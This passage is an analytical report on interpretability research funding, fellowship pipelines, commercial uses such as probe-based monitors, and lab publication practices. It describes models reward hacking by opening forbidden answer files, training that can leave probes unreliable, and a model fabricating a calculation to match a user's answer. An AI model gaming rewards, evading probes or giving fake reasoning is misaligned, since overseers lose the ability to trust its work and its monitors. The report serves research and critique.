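MATS is an independent charity that described itself as philanthropically funded in a call for applicants reposted on the mailing list DMANET (2026). Transformer says that a tight circle of donors linked to effective altruism funds both MATS and ARENA. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Kidd, has donated to MATS and recommended it to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes money from the Anthropic investor Jaan Tallinn. MATS also sponsors the podcast. Labenz disclosed all this and joked about the circular flow of money, but these ties left nobody in the conversation with much reason to challenge Kidd's figures.

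The terms of the two fellowships differ considerably. The stipend figure for Anthropic's fellows comes from Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, and the acceptance rates come from Kidd, who recalled Anthropic's only roughly.

| | MATS | Anthropic Fellows Program |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Philanthropic donors | Anthropic |
| Who mentors | Researchers at labs, non-profits and elsewhere | Anthropic researchers |
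| Length | 12 weeks, with a possible 6 to 12 months more | 4 months |
| Stipend | $1,250 a week, plus housing | $3,850 a week |
| Computing budget | $2,000 a week | About $15,000 a month |
| Applicants accepted | 4 to 7 per cent | About 2 per cent |

Most MATS fellows stay on after the 12 weeks. *Apply to MATS 9.0* reports that 75 of the 98 researchers in one cohort continued into the extension, and MATS's *Summer 2025* reports that about 80 per cent of applicants to the extension are accepted. With the extension, a fellow can spend more than a year on donors' money before needing an employer.

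Mentors influence the direction of a fellow's research more than the stipend does. MATS mentors include Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, Buck Shlegeris of the non-profit Redwood Research, and Stephen Casper, who suspected Anthropic's interpretability team of safety-washing. Applicants can therefore choose to apply to a critic of the labs. Mentors can also set their own entrance tests. Nanda asks applicants to spend ten hours on an interpretability problem of their choice, with help from AI if they like, and to present what they find. This test resembles the job fairly well, but it means a lab employee decides which beginners show promise.

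According to *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, 52 per cent of fellows' presentations that winter featured interpretability. For the cohort that began in January 2025, MATS deliberately reduced interpretability's share of the programme and took on more research on evaluations and on overseeing and controlling models. If donors and lab mentors had been using MATS to push people into interpretability, that share should have held up.

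MATS could cut back on interpretability because it had far more mentors than it needed. For that cohort, 87 people applied to be mentors and asked for 223 fellows in total, and MATS supported about 80. It also set up an independent advisory board to help choose the mentors. The cut came before Google DeepMind publicly made sparse autoencoders a lower priority in March 2025, so MATS wasn't simply copying that decision, although its mentors from DeepMind may have shared their doubts earlier. Labs also want research on oversight and control, so the cut doesn't show that MATS is free of their influence, but it does suggest that nobody was insisting on interpretability.

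### Anthropic's fellows

Anthropic openly acknowledges that its fellowship steers research. When it launched the pilot in December 2024, with 10 to 15 places over six months, it said earlier collaborations had shown that supporting newcomers could speed up progress on its own safety priorities. The programme has since shortened to four months and taken more than 200 fellows. Mentors pitch ideas, and each fellow chooses one and shapes it with the mentor. Fellows can therefore choose their project, but only from subjects that Anthropic's staff already want to study.

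Fellowship funding is large compared with donors' grants. At the rates in the table, four months of stipend and computing cost about $125,000 per fellow, excluding mentors' time. Eight fellowships would cost about as much as all the grants labelled "interpretability" in the July 2026 dataset combined.

Anthropic gains staff from its fellowship. Klein (2026) reported in *The AI Alignment Funding Boom* that more than 40 per cent of the first cohort joined the company full-time. Anthropic now gives a figure of over 35 per cent for all past cohorts. The lower percentage represents many more people. If the first cohort had the planned 10 to 15 fellows, 40 per cent would be four to six people, whereas 35 per cent of 200 fellows would be 70. The company says that these recruits came to work on AI safety and that it has helped many more fellows get safety jobs elsewhere, but it does not say how many.

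Fellows can work on mechanistic interpretability or on other areas such as AI security and model welfare. Anthropic doesn't publish a hiring rate for interpretability fellows, and it is hard to infer from the overall rate. For example, if 30 of 200 fellows worked on interpretability and the company hired 70 of the 200, those 70 could include 3 interpretability fellows or 25.

The programme's best-known interpretability result is more useful to outsiders than one might expect from a hiring pipeline. Fellows built and released an open-source version of the method that Lindsey and colleagues used to trace a model's step from Dallas to Texas, so anyone can apply it to the models it supports. According to the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program*, fellows mainly use outside resources such as open-source models, so their work doesn't depend on privileged access to Claude. But whether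 or not Anthropic intended this, a free, well-documented tool also encourages other people to work the way Anthropic does. Students who start with it are likely to ask the questions it can answer.

### Where MATS alumni work

MATS's best-known claim is that 80 per cent of alumni who finished before 2025 work on AI safety or security. Its website now gives 75 per cent for alumni in general. The drop may reflect recent fellows having had less time to find a job, rather than people giving up on safety. Kidd applied the 80 per cent to all 446 alumni at the time and called the jobs permanent, then added that some of these people were independent researchers living on grants. He thought that was a fine position, but most people would not call it a permanent job.

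The important number for a study of capture is how many alumni work for the companies whose models they study. *Apply to MATS 9.0* reports more than 200 alumni at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute, RAND, Redwood, METR, Apollo "and more", without a breakdown by employer. Only the first three of these are frontier developers, and the rest include a government body, a think tank and several non-profits, so the developers could have hired 30 of the 200 or 150. The MATS website has a longer list of employers, from Meta to the Center on Long-Term Risk, also without numbers.

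*MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* reports a more detailed but small survey from 2024. Of the 72 alumni who replied, 49 per cent had jobs or internships in alignment and 29 per cent were doing alignment research independently. The independent researchers are a large group outside any company, and most of them presumably relied on the same donors who had paid for their fellowship. However, only 46 per cent of alumni replied, and people who have moved away from safety were probably less likely to do so.

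People change subject, so we can't infer that half of these alumni are interpretability researchers from the fact that half of one cohort's presentations were about interpretability. For example, Marius Hobbhahn wrote about mechanistic interpretability around the time of his fellowship and now runs Apollo Research, which has become better known for testing models for deception.

### The comparison with AI PhDs

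Most AI researchers end up working at companies, so it would be unremarkable if a large share of interpretability researchers did too. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson found in *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (2023) that the share of new AI PhDs who went into industry rose from 21 per cent in 2004 to almost 70 per cent in 2020. Stanford's AI Index put it at about 71 per cent for 2022.

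This baseline is useful but doesn't match the fellowships very well. "Industry" covers every private employer, including banks, car makers and small software firms, while the worry about capture in interpretability is mainly about a few frontier developers. Most MATS fellows also don't have a PhD. The PhD figures record what people did soon after graduating, while the alumni figures include people who may have finished their fellowship several years ago.

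Here is how much the choice of comparison matters, with invented numbers. Suppose somebody traced 100 interpretability fellows, 100 new AI PhDs and 100 fellows from other areas of AI safety, and found them in these jobs:

| Group of 100 | Frontier developers | Other companies | Everywhere else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability fellows | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| New AI PhDs | 15 | 55 | 30 |
| Other safety fellows | 45 | 5 | 50 |

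Interpretability fellows are more than twice as likely as AI PhDs to join a frontier developer (40% against 15%), but less likely to go into industry overall (50% against 70%). Critics could cite the first comparison as evidence of industry capture, and defenders could cite the second against it. Interpretability fellows also join frontier developers slightly less often than other safety fellows (40% against 45%), so one could argue that the pattern is not specific to interpretability.

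The right comparison depends on the charge. If the charge is that researchers work for the companies they study, the relevant figure is the number who join frontier developers, and the industry baseline makes things look better than they are. If the charge is that labs favour interpretability over other safety research, the right comparison is with other safety fellows. The headline job figures from MATS or Anthropic don't allow that comparison, but the programmes could easily supply it, since they know what each fellow worked on and where most of them went.

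Anthropic's 35 per cent is harder to explain with a baseline, because it is the share who joined a single company. It would be very surprising if a third of new AI PhDs all joined the same one. But Anthropic chose these people, paid them and watched them work for months, and companies routinely run internships to hire the best interns. The figure is strong evidence that the fellowship is a recruitment channel, but weak evidence about what the fellows would have done without it, since many of them might have applied to Anthropic anyway.

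### Whether interpretability leads to capabilities work

The career-capital argument also holds that some people who enter through interpretability will later use their skills to make models more capable. The survey gives this little support, since only one of the 72 alumni who replied (1.4 per cent) was working on capabilities. However, *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* also names alumni on Anthropic's pretraining team, which handles the first and largest stage of building a model. Those alumni may not have studied interpretability, and some people on such a team may have aims besides making models stronger.

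The survey's low response rate could substantially affect this result. If 72 people were 46 per cent of the alumni, about 85 did not reply. If ten of those had gone into capabilities work, the true share would have been 7 per cent instead of 1.4. That would still be a small minority, but more concerning for a charity that exists to reduce the risks from AI.

Surveys of alumni also depend on how people classify their own jobs. Kidd says that "all safety work is capabilities work", and gives the example of training models with human feedback. Safety researchers developed this method to make models do what people want, and it then made chatbots useful enough to sell. Somebody who does that training today could honestly call it safety or capabilities work. So a survey can show whether alumni think they have left safety, but not whether a sceptic such as plex would agree with them.

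Pay gives people a reason to join the labs, but not much reason to leave safety work once they are there. Kidd believes that safety staff at frontier labs earn the same as other staff, and guesses that a junior engineer might start on about $350,000. He thought research scientists at the non-profit FAR AI earned between $100,000 and $170,000, though he said this might have gone up. On these figures, which he offered from memory, a newcomer could give up $180,000 a year or more by choosing the non-profit. That gap fits the argument's account of why people choose a subject that labs hire for, but equal pay within the labs would make the predicted move into capabilities less likely.

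Interpretability skills do transfer to other jobs. Kidd says that safety organisations have mostly wanted people he calls iterators, the scientists and engineers who run experiments day to day and build the tools for them. Interpretability gives beginners plenty of practice at this, as the commenter on plex's post argued. Labs' product teams want the same people. But Kidd expects managers to become scarcer than iterators as AI systems take over more of the coding, so a few months of interpretability experiments may soon be worth less on the job market.

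The interpretability alumni featured on MATS's website have gone into industry, government and independent research. Nina Panickssery, whose fellowship led to an award-winning paper on steering Llama 2, became a research scientist at Anthropic and has since mentored newcomers on alignment projects. Joseph Bloom, whom Nanda mentored, maintained two software packages that many interpretability researchers use and now leads the UK AI Security Institute's work on model transparency. Robert Krzyzanowski describes himself as an independent researcher. None of them went into capabilities work, but a recruitment page is unlikely to feature anyone who did.

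A better test would follow the same people for five or ten years and record every change of team. Many of today's interpretability researchers have been at a lab for only two or three years, so many may not have had time to move. Labs know who has transferred from an interpretability team to a training team, and could publish the number without naming anyone.

### Universities, non-profits and start-ups

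People also use fellowships to start organisations that compete with the labs for staff. About 10 per cent of MATS alumni have co-founded an AI safety organisation or research team, according to *Applying to MATS*, which puts the total at more than 30. Several of these groups study the insides of models. Jesse Hoogland, for example, became interested in how AI systems develop in training during his fellowship, and now directs Timaeus, which studies this. Hobbhahn says that Apollo almost certainly wouldn't exist without MATS, because founders need to know and trust each other, and the fellowship let them see how the others worked.

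This is evidence against a simple pipeline from fellowship to lab, but new organisations are not always independent. Non-profits mostly draw on the same small group of donors, and start-ups need investors, one of which is Anthropic. Kidd's remarks also suggest that the labs are growing faster than the rest of the field. He said that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling each year, while FAR AI doubled and the field as a whole grew by about a quarter. At those rates, the team's share of the field would be about 2.4 times as large after a year. The alignment science team is separate from Anthropic's interpretability team, so these figures are a sign of where safety jobs in general are going.

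People who join a lab can also leave later for other AI safety organizations. Jacob Hilton left OpenAI and now runs the Alignment Research Center, and METR's founder and several of its researchers also came from frontier labs, according to Transformer. These moves were within AI safety, not specifically interpretability.

Interpretability researchers can stay outside the companies by working at universities, provided they can do good work without the newest models. Kidd thinks they can, and says that fellows keep producing excellent interpretability papers on open-weight models such as Qwen because today's second-best models are about as capable as last year's best. MATS alumni have joined David Bau's group at Northeastern, the Mila institute in Montreal and research groups at Berkeley and New York University.

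Naomi Saphra, who described how academics took up the "mechanistic" label partly because students needed advisers, is due to become a professor at Boston University. She told Transformer that "academia is not hurting for students". One professorship is small compared with 200 Anthropic fellows, but a professor can supervise students for decades and write them the references they would otherwise need from someone at a lab. PhDs take years, so the effect on hiring will appear slowly, and only if those students don't follow most other AI PhDs into industry.

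## Whether interpretability earns money or makes models more capable

Labs that hire interpretability researchers may hope to get more than papers from them. plex suspected that the field's findings help labs build stronger models, but offered only one sentence about Hyena as evidence. Potts, a Stanford linguist, gave a longer list of examples in the discussion paper he wrote for Anthropic and Goodfire's 2025 meeting, to answer people who say that interpretability has never led to a major improvement in AI. Critics who fear capability gains and defenders who want the field to look useful both have a reason to overcount such gains.

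### Better designs for models

The table gives Potts's main examples of improved designs and what has become of each.

| Finding | Improvement | Use since then |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps in what an image classifier's first layer picked up (2013) | A better classifier for ImageNet, a standard image test | Newer designs have replaced it |
| Induction heads in language models | H3 and BASED, cheaper alternatives to attention | Mostly research models |
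| Image models storing information in patches of background | Register tokens | Meta's DINOv3 and other vision models |
| Attention sinks | Several changes to attention | Some large open-weight models |
| Weaknesses of absolute positional encodings | Encodings that cope with longer texts | Most language models |

Register tokens are the clearest case of interpretability improving a model. In 2023 Timothée Darcet and colleagues at Meta noticed spikes of activity in image models, often in patches of plain background. They worked out that the models were using these patches to store information about the whole picture. When they gave the models a few spare tokens to use instead, the spikes went away. But the models were already good, and the fix did not make them dramatically better. Most people in this dispute are also not mainly worried about image models.

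Induction heads matter more to plex's argument because the Hyena example depends on them. An induction head is a part of a language model's attention mechanism that finds an earlier match for the current word and copies what followed it. If a contract mentions "Acme Holdings" on page one, the head makes "Holdings" a more likely continuation the next time "Acme" appears. Attention compares every word with every earlier word, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. State space models need less computation because they carry a running summary forward, but in 2022 they wrote worse text than models with attention.

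Daniel Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues tested existing state space models on two small tasks from research on induction heads, one of which was to repeat whatever had followed an earlier word. The models struggled because they had trouble recalling particular words and comparing words with each other. The team designed H3 to do both, and it solved the tasks almost perfectly. Michael Poli and colleagues tested Hyena on similar tasks the following year.

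Interpretability contributed a test to these designs, but knowing how induction heads work did not tell anyone how to build a substitute for attention that needs less compute. Researchers had also been testing neural networks on copying and recall since at least 2014, so Fu and Dao's team might have found the same weakness without any interpretability research on transformers. H3 and Hyena did not replace attention in the leading language models, but related designs are in use. A descendant of Hyena is the basis of Evo 2, the Arc Institute's DNA model, which has to read extremely long sequences. Mamba, a later state space design that Dao also worked on, appears alongside attention in some commercial models. These are useful results, but a lab that funded interpretability in the hope of a better chatbot would have gained little from them.

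The design that came out of work on attention sinks has spread further, but interpretability's role in it is less clear. An attention head has to distribute 100 per cent of its attention over the text so far, even when none of it is relevant. Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues showed in 2023 that models therefore put much of their attention on the first few words, whatever those words are. If software deletes those words to save memory in a long conversation, the quality of the model's writing collapses. Keeping them prevents this, which was a practical gain in itself.

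Gated attention multiplies a head's output by learned values between 0 and 1, so a head with nothing to add can switch itself off and doesn't need a token to dump its attention on. Researchers on Alibaba's Qwen team reported in 2025 that they had trained more than 30 variants of gating and that this simple one consistently improved performance. They also found that it reduced attention sinks, which they gave as part of the reason it worked. The improvement therefore came from a large and expensive search, and the research on sinks helped explain the result. Networks in the 1990s already used gating, so somebody would probably have tried it anyway.

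At least one leading model now uses the design. *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* (Raschka, 2026) describes a gated form of attention in Kimi K3, a large open-weight model released in July 2026. It also lists NoPE ("no positional encoding") among the model's design choices, so Kimi K3 does without another of the improvements on Potts's list.

Potts's list is long because he defines interpretability broadly. He includes "free-form, ad hoc analyses" of how networks behave, and argues that all major innovations derive from such analysis. That may be true, but his definition counts much of ordinary machine learning as interpretability, including work by people on training teams who would never use the word. A lab can get that work without funding an interpretability team. If we count only the work of mechanistic researchers, the list of improvements to the design of language models is short, and most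 of them would probably have been made without those researchers.

Potts gives interpretability less credit for safety. When a version of GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour, traced the causes by informal analysis, and changed its later training and its instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody found a responsible circuit. Potts advises the field to win more concrete improvements to models and to "diversify away from AI safety", though he admits that favouring methods with a clear path to improvement could narrow the field's mission. This is close to the change that plex blames on the labs, but Potts is an academic, and he recommends it because he wants sceptical colleagues to take the subject seriously.

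### Training models on their own internal signals

A developer could, in principle, use interpretability to choose training data by scoring each document by the features it activates and keeping the useful ones. One commenter on plex's post said this was the only route to revenue they could see, but doubted it because reliable methods are costly to develop and run on large models, and researchers can already guess fairly well which data will help on a given benchmark.

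Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, cite three 2026 papers that use internal features to filter data. Their own work at Goodfire shows a limit of this approach. A model can learn sycophancy from the overall pattern of its training preferences even if no single example teaches it, so a filter that checks one example at a time has nothing to remove.

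Goodfire has put more effort into using features as rewards. In reinforcement learning, a model tries things and a grader rewards the good attempts. Grading is easy for mathematics or code, where a program can check the answer. Checking a long biography for false claims takes much more work, because a capable model has to search the web for each claim. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) tried to replace most of that checking with probes.

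The researchers worked with Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model from Google. They first had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model with web search, mark the false claims in Gemma's answers. They trained one probe to find factual claims in a text and another to predict which of these were false. When the second probe flagged a claim as false, they asked Gemma in a separate context to maintain, retract or correct it. Two more probes graded the retractions and corrections, and training rewarded the model for good ones. The grading probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, which made it harder for the model in training to earn rewards by altering its own activations.

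Prasad and colleagues report that the complete system made hallucinations 58 per cent less likely, with no loss on standard benchmarks. If the original Gemma made 100 false claims, the complete system would make 58 fewer. Only 10 of those 58 would be due to the trained model making fewer errors in the first place. Another 35 would come from inserting corrections into the answer while the model is still writing it, and 13 from the corrections fixing claims already made. With the probes monitoring it and its corrections inserted as it wrote, the untrained model made roughly 31 per cent fewer false claims. So a company could get more than half of the 58 per cent reduction without training on the probes.

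Grading an intervention with the probes cost about a ninetieth as much as grading it with Gemini. A company would still have to pay for Gemini to label the probes' training examples, but could then grade far more attempts than it could otherwise afford. This is a clear capability gain in the sense that it gets the same result for less money. The gain depends on interpretability because the probes work by reading the model's activations.

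Fel and colleagues extended the approach to other faults. They add a penalty to the ordinary training objective:

L(θ) = R(θ) + λ·ω(θ)

Here R is the usual objective, ω measures how far the model breaks a rule about an unwanted concept, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. For example, a model might earn 1 point for a correct answer. It can copy the answer from a file, which always works, or try to solve the problem, which works 30 per cent of the time. Without a penalty, copying earns 1 point and trying earns 0.3 on average, so training teaches the model to copy. If λ is 2 and a probe for cheating outputs 0.9 when the model copies and 0.05 when it doesn't, copying earns 1 − 1.8 = −0.8 and trying earns 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 on average.

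Goodfire ran an experiment much like this. *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, Booth's article for TIME, reports that models given maths puzzles and a file of answers they were told not to open learned to open it almost every time. The probe penalty cut this to nearly zero. When the researchers then gave the models chess problems, a model looked at the answers 99 per cent of the time without the earlier penalty and less than 1 per cent of the time with it. Fel and colleagues add that the models' honest performance did not suffer.

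The same framework can keep a model from relying on a concept, even if the model still represents it. Fel and colleagues tested this on a version of Waterbirds, an image classification benchmark, in which every waterbird in the training data appears over water and every landbird over land. A classifier can then score perfectly in training by looking only at the background. When they used interpretability to penalise the background's influence on the answer, they supplied information that the data lacked, and the model reached the best accuracy that could be expected, even on birds in the wrong setting.

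Labs have a business reason to want these methods, because a model that passes tests by finding the answer key has learned nothing that customers will pay for. But Amodei warned that training a model to look good in a scan may make the scan unreliable, and Fel and colleagues found cases where it did. When they used the probe's score only to decide which answers to reward, the original probe remained largely reliable. When they also let training adjust the activations the probe reads, the cheating still stopped, but the original probe worked much less well. In most settings they could train a new probe to find the concept again. In some of the image experiments, though, simple probes could no longer find it, while a more complicated detector could.

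Booth reports that Goodfire has tested the method only on models about a three-hundredth the size of the most advanced ones. Thomas Fel expects internal concepts to be easier to read in larger models. If he is right, the method should improve with scale, but only frontier developers can easily check this. Naomi Saphra told TIME that the method "could be a breakthrough", and that its use would depend partly on whether the improvements justify the human effort of finding and interpreting the patterns. The article discloses that TIME's owner is the chief executive of Salesforce, which has invested in Goodfire.

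### Cheap monitors for products

Companies that sell access to a model have to watch for criminal requests, and increasingly for misbehaviour by the model itself. They can use another language model to check everything, but one as capable as the first may double the cost. A probe costs very little because the model has already computed the activations it uses. On the podcast Latent Space, Goodfire's staff discussed probes that add almost no delay.

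Monitoring deployed models with probes is the best-established commercial use of interpretability. Google DeepMind reported in January 2026 that its research on probes had informed the monitors it runs on Gemini. Its researchers first had to design new kinds of probe, because existing ones that worked on short inputs did badly on very long ones. The same month, Anthropic published work on its own defences, which combined probes with a cascade in which a light classifier screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a heavier one. It reported a fortyfold reduction in computation compared with using a heavy classifier throughout. Both companies were describing their own products, but they had little to gain by running a monitor that didn't work.

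Goodfire also sells monitors. As a hypothetical example of what such a product might be worth, a monitor could cost 3 cents a session, while having a capable language model read the session would cost 15 cents. The monitor would catch 95 per cent of the bad sessions and wrongly flag 9 per cent of the safe ones.

The effect of these error rates depends on how common bad sessions are. If 100 of 10,000 sessions are bad, the monitor catches 95 of them. It also flags 9 per cent of the 9,900 safe sessions, which is 891. So only 95 of the 986 flagged sessions, about 10 per cent, are bad. A company that blocked every flagged user would block about nine innocent customers for each guilty one.

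The monitor is still useful as a filter. Checking all 10,000 sessions with it would cost $300, and sending the 986 flagged ones to the language model would cost another $148. The total of $448 is less than a third of the $1,500 it would cost to have the language model read every session. However, the filter would miss 5 bad sessions, so the language model would never check them.

If half of the sessions were bad, the same monitor would catch 4,750 bad sessions and wrongly flag 450 safe ones, so more than 90 per cent of its flags would be right. Bad behaviour may be this common in training runs. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that three leading open-weight models reward hacked, seeking the reward without doing the task as intended, in 50 to 96 per cent of attempts at common tests. Goodfire's examples range from copying a solution from memory to recognising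 a test and reasoning about its hidden checks, which is less clearly cheating. A company that sells cheating detectors has no reason to prefer a narrow definition. But even if the true rate were much lower, a developer could use the probes to find badly designed tests and repair them before training further.

The probes used for this are simple. Goodfire's researchers found the cheating signal by taking the difference between a model's average activations on short made-up code examples that involved cheating and on ones that didn't. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* calls linear probing "the dumbest possible technique", though a probe beat sparse autoencoders in Google DeepMind's test.

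Academics were using probes years before the boom in mechanistic interpretability, and companies that needed a cheap monitor would very likely have found them anyway. So probes, the most profitable interpretability tool, owe the least to the research that grew fastest. Some commercial products do draw on that research. In *Goodfire Ember*, Balsam, Deng and colleagues (2024) announced a platform that let developers work directly with a model's features. In 2025 Goodfire reported putting probes built on sparse autoencoders into production at Rakuten, the Japanese online retailer, to detect personal data.

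### What investors think Goodfire is worth

Goodfire's funding rounds give some idea of how much outside investors will put into interpretability. The company announced a first round of $7 million, led by the venture capital firm Lightspeed. SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025) reports that Menlo Ventures led the next round, in April 2025, and that Anthropic joined it. In February 2026 the company raised more at a valuation of $1.25 billion. SVDaily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026) puts that round at $150 million, despite the $125 million in its headline.

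Anthropic put $1 million into Goodfire's 2025 round, 2 per cent of the total. ITHome, a Chinese technology news site, reports that this was Anthropic's first direct investment in another start-up. A stake of that size gives Anthropic little power over Goodfire, though Anthropic's name may have helped to attract other investors. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, invested in the 2026 round. His philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences, gives grants for AI safety research, so he is in a similar position to the Anthropic shareholders who fund safety, except that Goodfire sells interpretability itself.

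Goodfire's *Our Series B* describes a platform for designing and monitoring models, and for scientific discovery, which means extracting what a model has learned about a subject such as biology. The customers for scientific discovery include the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute, so the company's income does not have to come only from AI developers. The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* reports that Silico, Goodfire's research agent, costs business customers $1,000 a month per user, and that research projects staffed by Goodfire's engineers can easily cost seven figures.

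These are high prices, but Goodfire doesn't publish its revenue, so they don't show that it earns much. If a buyer paid $5 billion for the company at 50 times its annual revenue, a very generous multiple, Goodfire would need sales of $100 million a year, or more than 8,000 Silico users paying full price. Investors are probably betting on what interpretability might become.

The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* says that OpenAI's leaders, including Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches. ITHome, relaying the report in November, adds that a senior OpenAI executive had suggested some commercial arrangement or a purchase for more than $5 billion, over four times Goodfire's February valuation. The purchase did not go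 ahead because Goodfire's managers thought they might do better by staying independent and selling to several developers. OpenAI later brought Goodfire in to help assess its models.

The price is unconfirmed, and an offer that nobody accepted is weaker evidence of value than a sale. OpenAI's motive is more informative. It became interested because it had an urgent safety problem, not because it had seen interpretability make a model more capable. This supports Amodei's view that safety and profit can align, and counts somewhat against plex's view.

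The outcome also shows how competition between labs can protect a company's independence. A company that sells to several developers has more to lose by joining one of them, and Goodfire's other customers might not have wanted OpenAI's staff near their models. But if developers become its main buyers, Goodfire will still depend on labs as a group and will build what they want.

### The claim that the black box was open

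Companies can benefit from interpretability without buying or using it if other people believe it has made AI safe. In 2023, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told a House of Lords committee studying large language models that recent advances had resolved the "black box" problem. The firm used this claim, which Casper complained about, to argue against strict rules for open-source models. Its founders and several well-known technologists, including John Carmack, also made a version of the claim in a letter to President Biden.

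The claim was plainly false at the time, since even two years later Lindsey and colleagues' method gave no satisfying insight on most prompts. The Anthropic paper that Casper criticised came out in May 2024, after the claim was made, so only Anthropic's earlier publicity could have contributed to it. We don't know whether the claim influenced any policy, because the people making it were also making several other arguments against regulation.

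This is the clearest case of somebody using interpretability for political benefit, and it didn't require any interpretability researcher to do anything wrong. An investor described a promising field as a finished one. Companies that sell interpretability have the opposite incentive, because they need customers to believe that AI models are still poorly understood. When Goodfire raised its $50 million, its chief executive, Eric Ho, said, "Nobody understands the mechanisms by which AI models fail". The investor's claim and Ho's can't both be right, and each suited the business of the person making it, but Ho's was much closer to the truth.

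### The fear that success would be dangerous

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about superhuman AI, wrote in *If Interpretability Research Goes Well, It May Get Dangerous* (2023) that he supported the research but didn't think all of it should stay public indefinitely. If researchers came to understand models well enough to advance the capability frontier significantly, he wanted them to keep that understanding closed. He accepted that secrecy would slow the research, and suggested sharing results freely within a network of people who had promised not to use them to advance capabilities.

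Suppose researchers discover why models lose track of long plans. A safety team could use the finding to judge whether a model can carry out a plan to escape its developer's control, and a training team could use it to make the next model better at planning, with neither needing the other's permission.

A steering method from 2026 is a small-scale example of interpretability research that can both improve models and be misused. According to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* (2026), a team led by Mikhail Belkin of that university and Adit Radhakrishnan of MIT changed the output of language models by manipulating concepts inside them, using much less computing power than existing methods. The team says the method could make training cheaper and more efficient. The team also got a model to give instructions on how to use street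 drugs. Because the researchers worked at universities, a rule that applied only to labs would not have prevented this.

None of the gains described so far looks large enough to have changed the pace of AI progress, though a lab could be keeping a larger one secret. The commenter on plex's post who credited the field's popularity to quick feedback thought interpretability would probably start to help capabilities as it improved. They were unsure whether it would ever help more than working on capabilities directly, because trying to understand mechanisms has historically been a poor way to make progress in AI.

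Goodfire's training research is the public work that comes closest to what Soares feared. Labs currently lose much effort to models that learn to cheat on imperfect tests, and Goodfire's *Intentional Design* compares today's training to steering by a fogged-up rear-view mirror. If probe-based penalties work on the largest models, developers will be able to train for longer on the imperfect tests they already have and get more capable models for the same money. They may also lose a warning sign, because visible cheating is a sign that a model's aims differ from its developer's, and a model that has merely learned not to set off a probe would not show it.

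Soares's remedy, a closed network of trusted researchers, would be hard to combine with a business because the market would be much smaller. Goodfire publishes its research freely and rents out its tools, and Ho told TIME that the more people do interpretability, the more people will use the company's platform.

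## Whether researchers who depend on companies can publish what they find

Publishing freely suits Goodfire's business, but a frontier developer sells the models its researchers examine, so a candid paper may help its rivals or worry its customers. Any distortion most likely happens after the research is finished and before it is published, so the evidence comes from former staff, leaks, and papers that a company published despite having some reason not to.

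### Who approves a paper

Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for very capable AI, said publication review was one of his reasons for leaving in October 2024. He wrote that OpenAI had become so high-profile, and reviewed its outputs from so many angles, that it was hard for him to publish on all the subjects that mattered to him. He also thought some limits were reasonable in industry and had helped write the company's policies. WIRED reported in December 2025 that Tom Cunningham, an economist, had left OpenAI because he thought its economic research was drifting into advocacy. People familiar with the matter told WIRED that the company had become reluctant to publish research on how AI might harm the economy.

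There are similar accounts of Google DeepMind. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing current and former staff, reported that the company now delayed generative AI papers it considered strategic by six months, and that researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth releasing. One employee said the company had blocked a paper showing that Gemini was less capable or less safe than rivals such as GPT-4, and had also blocked a paper on vulnerabilities in ChatGPT because publishing that one might look like retaliation. A person close to the company denied that it blocks papers on security flaws, and said it gives other firms time to fix them first.

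None of these accounts is about interpretability, and reviewers can have good reasons to hold up a paper, such as protecting a trade secret. A six-month delay doesn't distort much, since readers eventually get the same result. The blocked comparison with GPT-4 is more worrying. If the employee is right, Google DeepMind withheld a finding because of what it showed about a product. An interpretability paper that made Gemini look bad would presumably go through the same reviewers.

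### Results that companies published anyway

In March 2025 Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind published a long post on the test in which an ordinary probe beat sparse autoencoders at spotting harmful requests. Probes limited to a few autoencoder features fitted the training examples well but did clearly worse on unfamiliar jailbreaks.

The researchers then tried to explain the autoencoders' poor results. They suspected that the general text used for training contained too little conversation, but training the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap. They also fitted a probe to the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations. It did worse than the probe fitted to the original activations, so the autoencoder had probably lost some of the relevant information. The team then made the method a lower priority.

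The finding undercut Google DeepMind's own recent work. Eight months earlier the company had released Gemma Scope, a collection of more than 400 sparse autoencoders, and its researchers had stored more than 20 million gigabytes of activations to train them. But the finding was about a research method, not about Gemini, the product Google sells. It also helped the product teams by showing that a cheap monitor worked better than an expensive one. The post is good evidence that company researchers can publish results that hurt their own field, but much weaker evidence that they could publish a result that hurt the company.

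Anthropic has passed a slightly harder test by publishing an unflattering finding about a product that people use for advice. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for five times the cosine of a large number, rounded down, and mentioned that the user had got 4. The model wrote out what looked like a calculation, with a cosine of about 0.8. Their graph showed that it had started from the user's answer and worked backwards to a cosine that would produce it.

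However, every developer's models probably do this sometimes, so the finding gave customers no reason to switch. The paper that Google DeepMind reportedly blocked compared its model with a rival's. A company that worries about its image would presumably publish faults that all models share and hold back those that make its own model look worse than its competitors'. The published record fits that pattern, but it would also fit if interpretability researchers seldom compared companies' models, which is hard to do without access to both.

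### What outsiders can check without permission

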